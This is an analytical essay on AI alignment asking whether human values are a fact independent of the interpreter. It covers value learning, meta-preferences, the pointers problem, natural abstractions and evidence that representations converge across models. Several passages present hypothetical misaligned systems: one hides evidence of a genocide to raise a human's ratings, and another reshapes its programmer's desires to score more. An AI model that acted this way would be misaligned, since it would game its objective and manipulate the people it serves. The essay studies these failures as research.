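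Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who misperceives outcomes. Suppose he chooses between two restaurants that serve good meals 20% and 60% of the time, and he remembers half of the bad meals as good. The restaurants then seem to him to serve good meals 60% and 80% of the time. His choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose restaurants really are that good, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two users apart. An observer who can intervene sometimes can. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because he explains the failures away. But this test can't identify a user who perceives every failure correctly and overlooks some successes, since he reacts to a run of failures as an unbiased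 user would.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's messages but differ in what she prefers, any method that uses only the archive is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified assumptions can distinguish the two worlds.

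Inference from behaviour can work very well when the assumptions are good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economics and machine learning, which both face the problem that several reward functions explain the same behaviour. It describes a model that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. It is safe to assume that most drivers want to reach their destinations, but comparable assumptions about loyalty or ambition are much harder to justify.

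None of these results shows that values are interpreter-relative. Two worlds can differ even if they look the same to an observer, so there may be a fact about what a person wants even if her behaviour does not reveal it. Concluding that there is no such fact requires the further premise that nothing else about her settles what she wants.

### Evidence from brains, evolution and other values

The woman's brain is the obvious place to look for more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has only her policy, whereas Lewis's interpreter had all the physical facts about Karl. A neuroscientist might find neurons that respond more strongly to the game than to the errand, and might change her choice by stimulating them. That would make the indifferent planner hard to believe, because something in her brain would plainly be comparing the options. The anti-rational planner would be harder to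 exclude, because the neuroscientist would still have to decide whether the neurons register how much she wants an option or how much she wants to avoid it.

Evolution alone doesn't show that animals want to avoid starvation. An animal that wanted to starve but always chose the worst means to that end would eat as well as any other and leave as many descendants. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, made a related point when someone proposed using evolution as evidence. Steiner argued that evolution is evidence of what a person probably wants only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and we learned that by interpreting other creatures.

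The way a person's values fit together provides a different kind of evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts and argues that many of a person's values follow from their other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health and other things he surely values.

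His other example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu. On de Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's value to her is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the other things she values. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and its absence 0, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Vaccination is then worth (−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.3) = 20. A system given her attitude to flu can work out her attitude to the vaccine before she faces the choice, and one that observes her getting vaccinated can infer that she dislikes flu.

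This is useful for predicting what people want in situations nobody has seen, but it does not by itself rule out the anti-rational reading. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values, flu is worth +100 and the vaccination is worth −20. All the relations between her values stay the same, and an anti-rational Miriam still gets the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx's method assumes that people act to get what they want, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

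That assumption is not arbitrary, though. If a state reliably steers Miriam away from something, nobody would say that being in that state is wanting it, so the meaning of "want" is enough to rule out the wildest interpretations.

Subtler cases remain open. Steiner asks whether his own goal is to survive. If it is, driving may be an irrational habit he acquired from his culture because he has a poor feel for statistics. If driving is reasonable, his goal must be more complicated than survival. Both readings use "want" in the ordinary sense, but a value learner's decision about whether to talk him out of driving would depend on which one it adopted. The case for interpreter-relativity is strongest here because, even if brain scans showed which considerations influence him, somebody would still have to decide which of these are part of his goal and which are mistakes.

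### The true approximation of pi

Steiner and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on Wentworth's post about the pointers problem, the difficulty of connecting the concepts in a person's model of the world to things outside it. The post's toy model contained an agent whose true values were a unique function of its own model of the world. Steiner remarked that one of the difficulties is smaller in reality, because humans have no unique set of true values. Talking about someone's values assumes a certain way of describing the world, and under some other descriptions such talk makes no sense. We therefore can't require an AI system to maximise people's true values. We can only ask it to model people, perhaps with some requirements on how it does so, and to satisfy the values in the model.

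Wentworth saw no reason to think a person has more than one set of values. Humans are not perfect utility maximisers, and they think at several levels of abstraction, but that isn't the same as having several models of the world. If people did have more than one set of values, he thought it would be wrong for a system just to pick one and satisfy it.

Steiner replied that he meant the abstractions people use to describe humans, not the ones humans use. He asked whether there is a true rational approximation of π. The fraction 22/7 is fairly accurate, 355/113 is more accurate but harder to remember, and 3 is the easiest to remember. Which is best depends on how someone wants to trade simplicity against precision, and he thought that human values involve a vast number of such trade-offs. An agent whose mind was written in explicit logic could point to the part that specifies its values, but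 humans can describe their values only by the effects on their behaviour, which requires choosing how to divide up the world.

The fraction 22/7 is too large by about 0.00126, and 355/113 by about 0.00000027, which makes it roughly 4,700 times as accurate. Neither is the true approximation of π, but once somebody sets a limit on the denominator, there is a definite best one. For denominators below 50, it is 22/7. Interpreter-relative values could work like this, with a right answer given a purpose and a standard. But we can calculate these errors only because π has an exact value. If people's values are like π, Wentworth is right and the models are approximations to something. Steiner needs the thing being approximated to be the whole physical person, who is definite but is not a set of values.

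In his answer, Wentworth agreed that a person's values probably rank only some outcomes and leave others unranked, though he thought this did not remove the problem in his post. He also agreed that values make no sense at the level of atoms, and that someone could model the same physical system as wanting different things at different levels. But he denied that "human values" therefore has no unique referent. He imagined building a robot and hard-coding a utility function into it. At the level of atoms, the robot's goals are no more real than a human's. An engineer who described the robot as an electronic circuit might ascribe different goals to it than one who described it in assembly code. Yet when Wentworth speaks of "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot", it is clear what he means, because the phrase belongs to his own model of the world, which supplies the right level of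 description.

The robot example shows that there can be a fact about what an agent values even when several interpretations fit its behavior. Suppose a wiring fault makes the robot do the opposite of what its utility function recommends, so that it scatters dirt although its programmer assigned a high score to clean floors. Anyone who only watched it would probably conclude that it liked dirt. The programmer would know that this was wrong and could point to the line of code that gives clean floors a high score.

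But the example works because a programmer wrote that line and labelled it. Nobody wrote a utility function into the tired woman, so something else has to determine what "her values" refers to. Pointing at examples works only if one already has a rough idea of what kind of thing they are examples of, and Wentworth and Steiner may draw different ideas from their own models of the world. The phrase would then be unambiguous to each of them, but they might not mean the same thing by it.

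### Asking people how to model them

Steiner developed a positive view in a series of posts on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Writers who apply the law to AI often assume that people have true values and that a powerful system will find situations where its imperfect estimate differs from them. Steiner drops this assumption of true values, so we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The danger, on his view, is that a system might model people in ways they object to, settle disagreements between models in ways they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences.

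To choose between models, Steiner appeals to *meta-preferences*, our preferences about how others should interpret us. The woman might want an assistant to treat her late-night gaming as a lapse, or she might resent this as patronising. Steiner thinks the system should learn how she wants it to model her, and that this needs no deeper justification.

The obvious worry is that this is circular. Her wishes about models are also wishes, so the system needs a model of her before it can find out what they are. Steiner acknowledges the self-reference and considers it acceptable. Whether he is right depends on the case. Suppose there are just two models, one that counts her *desires* as her values and one that counts the *principles* she endorses. Each model implies an answer about which of the two she would want the system to use:

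| The desire model implies that she wants | The principle model implies that she wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The desire model | The desire model | The system settles on desires |
| The principle model | The principle model | The system settles on principles |
| The desire model | The principle model | It keeps whichever model it started with |
| The principle model | The desire model | It switches back and forth for ever |

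In the first two cases the circularity is harmless, because the system reaches the same result from any starting point. In the third, the developers' starting point determines the result, and in the fourth the procedure gives no answer.

Steiner's procedure fails if the system starts with the anti-rational planner, which assumes that the woman always acts against her wishes. Suppose we ask her whether she wants us to interpret her as rational, and she says yes. The system will conclude that she wants the opposite, and nothing she says can correct it. So the procedure can improve a reasonable first model, but it can't replace the normative assumptions that make the model reasonable. How simple a system's initial state could be is one of the unsolved problems Steiner lists.

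He also wants systems to avoid strange situations where the acceptable models conflict. One commenter objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, since the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. That seems right, so a cautious system can postpone choosing between models but can't always avoid it.

Even if Steiner is right, a value-learning system can still be wrong about what the woman values. Once the developers have chosen a first model and a rule for revising it according to what people say, her meta-preferences under that model are a fact about her. This fact depends on the interpreter but not on the learner, as long as the developers make the interpretive choices rather than the system. If the system could choose the model, it could pick whichever one made her easiest to satisfy, and it could hardly fail.

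### Values as whatever best compresses reward

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later proposed a standard for choosing between interpretations that doesn't depend on how people want others to model them. Their essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* starts with a video of an imaginary object called a "squirgle". Although no squirgle exists, viewers can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that many images are easier to describe as views of one object. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a person's values are real in the same way. In their analogy, the reward signals that her brain receives correspond to the images on the screen, and her values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values would compactly describe those signals.

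Suppose a record of 1,000 signals takes 8,000 bits to store. If one set of values takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 2 bits per signal unexplained, the total is 2,500 bits, and the saving justifies attributing those values to her. A description with one set of values for her youth and another for later life might take 1,000 bits and leave 1.8 bits per signal, for a total of 2,800, so we should say that her values stayed the same. If the second description left only 1 bit per signal, the total would be 2,000, and we should say that her values changed.

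This lets Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a change in values from a discovery about them. Pregnancy and ageing can alter the signals for years, which counts as a change in values. A man who thinks he wants power, but finds he is squeamish about trampling on others to get it, has probably learned something about the values he already had. They compare a drug rush to half of a television screen turning blue, which a sensible viewer would attribute to interference with the screen.

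Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivational systems for AI safety, objected most strongly to the part about drugs. Some people say that a drug is hacking their reward system, but others say that they love it. Byrnes distinguishes the idea of taking the drug from the idea of *myself* taking the drug, and says that each can seem good or bad separately. People say "I want it" when the second idea seems good, and otherwise describe the urge as an intruder. In his example, someone whose allergy pill makes him sleepy blames the pill at first, but eventually says "I'm just tired" and goes to bed, having come to see the urge as his own. So whether a signal reveals someone's values or interferes with them depends partly on how that person pictures himself. Wentworth thought that most of this was compatible with the essay, because a person's model of the world includes a model of himself. That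 reply doesn't resolve Byrnes's objection to the drug example, since two people who feel much the same rush can still differ on whether the urge is their own.

Byrnes also questioned the word "real". A concept can help predict someone's sensations without corresponding to anything in the physical world, and he thought the essay had shown only that values help with prediction. Wentworth replied that temperature is a respectable concept even though, in a Bayesian calculation, someone who knew the velocity of every particle in an ideal gas would still be slightly uncertain about its temperature. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only directly observable things are real, but it doesn't show that a person's reward signals support a single set of values as clearly as particle velocities support a single temperature.

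Another commenter cited a finding, which Byrnes had discussed, that rats dislike intensely salty water until they lack salt and then seek it out. The commenter thought it was more insightful to say that the rats always valued a healthy balance than to say that they stopped hating salt and started loving it. Wentworth replied that this also depends on compression. If the shorter description uses one constant value, that is the rats' true value, but if it uses two different values, their values changed.

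The proposal makes the choice of interpretation much less arbitrary, but some choices remain. Somebody has to decide that reward signals are the right data, and two quite different sets of values might compress them almost equally well, as Dennett thought could happen with behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell say plainly that their claim is empirical. They admit that if a person's reward signals don't compress well in this way, a sceptic would be entirely correct to say that the person's estimates of her own values are not estimates of anything.

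## Whether different minds would form the same concept of human values

Two interpreters who want a compact description of the tired woman might still settle on different ones. Aliens or AI systems might predict her very well using concepts unlike the human concepts of wants and principles. "Her values" would then be just one species' way of describing her. But if very different learners kept arriving at the same concept of her values, that concept could hardly be an artefact of one observer.

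Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* predicts this kind of convergence for many concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system, and that these summaries are the objects and concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. A robot that had to avoid the cat would need the same two facts.

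"Tree" is the easy case. Examining one tree tells you a lot about others, and even an alien with a radically different worldview could notice this. An alien that had never seen Earth, or that cared about nothing on its surface, would probably lack the concept of trees, much as people who have never seen snow may lack the concept of snow. But people who move somewhere snowy soon learn the concept, and the hypothesis predicts that the alien would do the same with trees.

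"Human values" is a much harder case, because people disagree about what the phrase covers and values can't be observed directly. Wentworth's research strategy depends on such concepts. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, he proposes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts, look among them for a good alignment target, and redirect the system towards it. This only works if the system already has a suitable concept.

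If different minds formed the same concept of human values, that would count against the view that people's values are interpreter-relative. It would not show that values could exist without minds. Aliens who studied humans would probably form a concept of human pain, even though pain cannot exist without minds.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, the post Steiner and Wentworth were discussing when they argued about "true values", explains why a value learner would need to share people's concepts. It treats a person as an agent with a model of the world. The model contains a few things she observes, such as the light reaching her eyes, and many *latent variables*, which she infers. The tired woman hears a weak voice on the phone and infers that her friend is hungry. She chooses the action that maximises her expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in her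 model. Her utility u depends mostly on the latent variables, since she cares about her friend's hunger and not about the sound of the phone.

She can only act on an estimate, but the estimate isn't what she cares about. If the household assistant played her a fake recording of her friend enjoying dinner, her estimate would go up even though her friend was still hungry. She also cares about some things she will never find out, such as whether strangers on another continent are happy. Her choices may be no evidence of how much she cares, because none of them affects those strangers.

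So a system meant to help her has to aim at the real things she values. But u is defined only for variables in *her* model, so the system has to work out what those variables correspond to in the world, or in its own model. This is called the pointers problem. Wentworth thinks that working out this correspondence is the hard part of pointing an AI system at human values, rather than working out the values themselves.

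His first example is a system that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country that the news seldom covers. Suppose she would rate a world −100 if she knew it contained a genocide, and 0 if it were peaceful but otherwise identical. If the pictures reveal the mass graves 60% of the time, and she assumes there are none when she sees none, her average rating for the worlds with a genocide is −60. If the pictures reveal the graves only 5% of the time, it is −5. The system therefore learns that she prefers genocides to be hidden, and if it maximises her ratings, it can gain 55 points by making the graves less likely to appear in the pictures, without saving anyone.

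Asking her to rank the system's possible actions instead would help only if she could predict their consequences. She might not even have the concepts to describe them, just as a premodern person could have made little sense of genetic engineering.

The second example is a man who values the happiness of ghosts. He wants the ghosts to *be* happy, so merely convincing him that they are would not give him what he wants. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable he cares about. His concern for ghosts may feel to him just like the woman's concern for her friend feels to her, and both are equally facts about a mind, but they differ in what exists outside the mind.

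If a value learner uses the man's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, his values may be undefined. Natural abstractions could avoid this problem in the woman's case. If "hungry friend" is a concept that both she and the system would form, the system can take the variable from its own, better-informed model and apply her values to that. It would then act on the friend's actual hunger, even when she was mistaken about it. There is no shared variable for the ghosts, so the system would need some further rule.

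The pointers problem also limits the comparison between values and pain, because whether the woman gets what she values is usually a fact about the world outside her mind, even though what she values is a fact about her mind.

### Three claims about convergence

People who discuss whether human values are "natural" often run three claims together. Wentworth has different views on each of them:

| Claim | What aliens would do if it is true | Wentworth's view |
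|---|---|---|
| **The things people care about are natural abstractions** | Form concepts of trees, food and friends after observing Earth | Probably true |
| **People's concept of their values is a natural abstraction** | Form roughly the same concept after studying humans | True, he has argued |
| **The values themselves are natural abstractions** | Form a concept of these values without ever meeting humans | Agnostic |

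One summary of Wentworth's work reported that he was about 70% confident that systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth corrected this, saying that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the first claim, that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He needs only the first claim to deal with the pointers problem. That claim doesn't cover how much anyone values the inputs, so a system could share every concept a person has and still not know whether she prefers trees or car parks.

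Wentworth defended the second claim by comparing human values to trees. Both are complicated, messy products of evolution, but the concept "tree" still summarises what you can learn from one tree about distant trees, and the concept "human values" summarises what you can learn from one person's values about the values of people far away. He was answering the objection that nothing about human values should be natural, because evolution produced them as a pile of rough heuristics that happened to help people reproduce. He claimed that the *concept* is a natural abstraction of the heuristics, not that the heuristics are a natural abstraction of anything.

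Another commenter illustrated the difference between the second and third claims with shapes. Most civilisations would probably have the concept of a sphere. Few would think of the exact shape of a human body, but any that dealt with humans would need some shorthand for it. The commenter thought human values are like the body, not the sphere. This seems right, and it is enough for value learning, because any system that learns from people deals with humans and so would need a concept of their values.

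The second claim is less secure than the comparison suggests. One critic argued that trees exist, whereas psychologists introduced "human values" in the twentieth century as one description of the mind among many, and that an AI system might find a better one. Wentworth answered that people had recognised long before then that others wanted things. The critic replied that someone fasting wants to eat but has decided not to, and that a robot should respect the decision. Wentworth said that he and the critic were evidently trying to point at the same thing, and that this was evidence of a natural abstraction. But he took both desires and decisions to be natural abstractions. If both are, we can't use naturalness to determine which of them "human values" refers to.

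Wentworth is most doubtful about the third claim. Differences between distant cultures are the main evidence that makes him think human values are not a natural abstraction. He suspects niceness and cooperation are better candidates, although even these may be natural only in a world full of human minds.

### What the natural latents theorem proves

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind can be sure that another has a counterpart to its concept. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. For example, these might be two well-separated regions of a gas in a sealed container. The theorem assumes that:

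- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- Each of them uses a latent variable that explains everything the two parts have in common. Once you know its value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that each part alone determines it. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of the gas is a good approximation to a natural latent. You can work it out from either region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

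The proof has two directions. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, they share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, if Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's whichever valid latent he uses, the guarantee must hold when he uses X₁ itself, which accounts for everything X₁ shares with X₂. So X₁ alone must determine her latent, and by the same argument, so must X₂.

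The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The majority is nearly always the same in both batches, and on average one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

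This answers Quine's worry that two models could make the same predictions with completely different internal workings, but only where a natural latent exists, and often there isn't one. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always equal in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent.

A person's values may not meet these conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the tired woman for a year and treat the first and second six months as X₁ and X₂. Each half might well reveal what she values. But the halves also resemble each other because she has the same job, income and bad back throughout, so her values alone don't satisfy mediation. If there is a natural latent here, it contains everything stable about her, and someone still has to identify which part of it is her values. A different choice of observations might isolate them better, but the theorem doesn't specify which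 observations to choose.

The theorem also does not rule out the anti-rational planner. Suppose Alice models the woman as rational, with a latent of +1 for preferring the game, while Bob models her as anti-rational, with a latent of −1. Each can compute the other's latent by changing the sign, so the theorem is satisfied, but they would try to help her in opposite ways. The theorem guarantees that the two latents contain the same information, but not that both observers take that information to be about what she wants.

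### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the theory in 2023, when it was less developed. They objected, among other things, that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. For example, two particles might be either both near position +1 or both near −1. You can then infer either position from the other, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre, which is near +1 or −1, and the distance between the particles, which is near 0 in both cases. You can't infer the centre from the distance, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not resolve this objection, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe.

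Chan and colleagues also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard it is to use information. A well-encrypted message contains the whole original in principle, but nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, an AI system's concepts might determine ours without there being any practical way to derive ours from them. That objection still stands too, since Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's even if the function took far too long to compute.

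The 2025 theorem does better on a third point, because Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds apply to ordinary, finite cases. Earlier results concerned what remains predictable at infinite distance, where even the speed of a rotating gear is irrelevant, though it matters a great deal to someone standing next to the machine. But Wentworth and Lorell's argument that real learners will tend to use natural latents is only informal. They argue that systems with limited capacity do well to keep the smallest summary that lets them predict one thing from another. Chan and colleagues noted that no theorem showed this, and complained that there had been hardly any experiments on what Wentworth himself considered an empirical claim. In a later review, Jenner stood by the critique and regretted not saying more plainly how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than his own view.

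### Evidence from trained networks

A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space, with similar items close together. In *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that these arrangements of points are becoming more alike across models as the models grow, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They suggested that the models are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

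Their best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each pair, the test finds the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model places closest to the caption, then counts how many of these pictures and captions come from the same pairs. The overlap with vision models tended to be greater for stronger language models.

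Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. Some similarity scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives bigger models more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of models, this reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure called CKA, but left it at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour test. They concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

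Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even that. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models may share some because nothing more similar is available. The two models they mainly studied shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in that collection, but only 0.8% when it was expanded to 15 million items. In the larger collection, given a picture of a car, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their results differ even though both are sensible. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to cover the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

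The latest paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), partly restores the case for a shared overall structure. For each model, the study connected all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models had in common. All 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The study then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two models. Under the mildest rule, a link whose length differed by 10% kept 91% of its credit, and the overall score fell to 83% of its original value. Under a much stricter rule, such a link counted for practically nothing, and the score fell to 5.5%. More importantly, the advantage of larger models shrank as the rule became stricter. So the models seem to match in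 which items are related, but much less in how closely. The study used the same small collection of items, so it doesn't answer the objection that agreement about details disappears in a large one.

Some results look more favourable to convergence. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without matched examples. The translations were good enough to recover information about diseases from patient records. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that a simple rotation, also learned without matched examples, could translate between representations of brain scans from different people looking at pictures. But text models learn from human writing, and people have similar brains, so neither result is much evidence about learners that are very different from each other.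 Against convergence, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of a mathematical task.

For value learning, agreement on broad categories may not be enough. Two systems could both class the woman's errand as an act of kindness but disagree about whether a comforting lie is more like kindness or fraud. They would agree in most situations, but the difference would matter when a system had to decide whether to tell her, falsely, that her friend was fine.

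Two papers also raise philosophical doubts about what similar arrangements would prove. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become alike but objects to the claim that they converge on reality, because reality isn't a representation that others could come to resemble. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity cannot solve the *disjunction problem*. Suppose something in an animal's head responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses, or it might represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark, and even a perfect match between two animals would not show which. Similarly, two networks might share a representation that responds both to happy people and to convincing pictures of happy people. This is the pointers problem again, since a system that pursued whatever activated that representation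 might settle for the pictures.

### Human values inside language models

A few studies look directly at how language models represent human values. Most use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict.

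*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values that a model expresses by default with those it expresses when a prompt asks for them. For each of Schwartz's ten values, it isolates a direction in the model's internal space that the two kinds of expression share. The plane that best fits these ten directions captures 72.5% of the variation between them, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length. On this plane, the values cluster into the broader groups that Schwartz described.

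*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also finds that values from the same group have similar vectors inside a model. But some values that Schwartz considered opposites, such as security and self-direction, had similar vectors too. One possible explanation is that people often mention these opposites together because they conflict, as in arguments about freedom and safety. A system that learned mainly from such arguments could learn that two values are related without learning that they conflict.

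*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) gives models 1,000 short Russian texts, each labelled by two people, and asks which of the ten values each text mainly expresses and which two come next. The study treats whether a model can recognize a value as something to establish before asking whether it endorses that value. This order makes sense, although recognizing a value doesn't by itself lead a model to endorse it.

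These studies support the second of the three claims more than the third. They show that a system trained on a lot of human writing can form a concept of human values with roughly the structure psychologists expect. But that writing is full of people explaining, praising and condemning one another's values, and some of it is by psychologists. A learner that had only watched people might organise the same behaviour differently.

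### Too many concepts of value

Steiner worries that even if AI systems form natural concepts of human values, they may form a large number of very similar ones. A system might have separate concepts for what people choose, what they say they want, what they endorse and what they admire in others, because each helps to predict something.

One commenter replied that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more learning methods favour them, and that a system will mostly use the most natural ones. The same commenter guessed that the most natural concept would be some kind of summary of human values, not the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Another commenter answered that this sounded like the problem Steiner had described, and it is. A concept that is natural in Wentworth's sense is good for prediction. The tired woman's weakness for games at midnight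 is at least as useful for predicting how she spends her evening as the principles she endorses, but that doesn't make it a better target.

Wentworth responds to worries about near-duplicate concepts by arguing that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, but there is no continuous range of concepts that are almost "tree". A critic compared concepts to the palette of a compressed image. The best 100 colours for reproducing a picture of a dog change slightly with the angle of the photograph and with how you measure errors. Wentworth replied that such differences are slight. Given points that form six clumps in two rows, different methods may find six clusters, or two, or three, but not every number in between.

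That answer works when the clumps are well separated, as trees and lamp posts are, but nobody has shown that loyalty, obedience and fear of disapproval are separated this clearly. A slight difference between two versions of a concept may also matter more in a system that pursues the concept than in one that only uses it to make predictions, because the first may look for extreme cases where the two versions differ.

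### Concepts that depend on what the observer wants

A more basic objection is that people with different wants form different concepts. Two people may both want "good food", but if one means pizza and the other fish, they agree only on the words. The same goes for "a good world". Wentworth accepts that what a mind cares about affects which concepts it uses, since an alien with no interest in Earth wouldn't use the concept of a tree. But he denies that it affects which natural concepts are available.

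A defender of the hypothesis tried to show with a small model that agreement on an abstract concept is still worth having. The model has six possible worlds, a to f. One person ranks the first three a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, but both think d, e and f are far worse. If we group the first three worlds as x and the rest as y, both people prefer x to y, so they can agree to aim for x.

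The critic replied by making the second party a flatworm. World a is now the human's ideal, b is the world as it is, and c is the flatworm's ideal. Suppose the human rates them 100, 50 and 10, and the disasters 0. She prefers x to y, but a system given only that preference could choose c, which she rates 90 points below her ideal. The defender was right that x is better than disaster for both of them. But most of her values concern the choice among the worlds in x, and the shared concept leaves that choice out.

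*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that work on natural latents keeps using gases, dogs, biased coins and trees as examples and rarely covers friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a list of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. The later cases may be hard, since one commenter doubted that even "chair" is natural, because what rocking chairs and airplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them. A creature that never sat down would have little reason to group them.

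Another reader proposed adding honesty. An ant trap makes ants think the poison they carry home is food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. The reader suggested that this is because we don't regard ants as beings we communicate with, and worried that a superintelligent system might regard humans the same way. Somebody else added that approval is part of the meaning of words like "honesty". People hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest partly because they think ambushes are sometimes justified, whereas luring the enemy with a white flag seems to them both dishonest and wrong.

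A system could still learn all of this as a fact about people. If it could predict that people will excuse the ant trap and the ambush but condemn the false surrender, it would in that sense share the human concept of honesty. But it might plan its own actions using a different concept, one that requires honesty only toward its equals. Anyone searching its internal concepts for a target would have to tell these two apart, and they would differ mainly in how they classify the system's own dealings with humans.

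## What happens to the target when minds change

A system could share people's concept of human values and still cause trouble by changing those values. The household assistant, for example, might do this by constantly recommending games. So if values depend on minds, a system that can change minds can apparently change its own target.

### A system told to do what its maker wants

Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), imagined a programmer who builds an AI system on the principle "Do what I want". Suppose the system ends up scoring outcomes like this:

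| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

The programmer starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to make. The system could make some X and score 20, but it scores 60 by making him strongly want Y and then producing plenty of Y. If Y is iron atoms, the system's scoring rewards it for turning everything it can into iron.

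Yudkowsky argued that this design can't be patched. If the programmer caps the score for strong desires, the system still gains by making him want something it is certain to provide. If he forbids it to change him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. And if he forbids particular ways of changing him, it has a reason to look for others.

He traced the fault to the question the system is built to answer. He contrasted an ordinary calculator, which works out what 2 + 3 is, with one built to answer "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?" The second calculator can display 5 or 400, and whatever it displays is correct. Similarly, the programmer's system can make almost any outcome count as what he wants. Its target depends on what the system does to him, so it is not learner-independent.

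Yudkowsky wrote that people don't usually judge the future this way. If they did, they would be delighted by an offer to make them strongly want something easy to get. A commenter objected that ascetics do much the same thing to themselves, and that many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Someone replied that such people change what they want only as a means and keep their deeper aims. That seems right about the juice, since people would take the pill for health and pleasure, which they already value. But few parents would take a pill that made them indifferent to their children, even if it made their lives much easier.

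### Rigid designation and the murder pill

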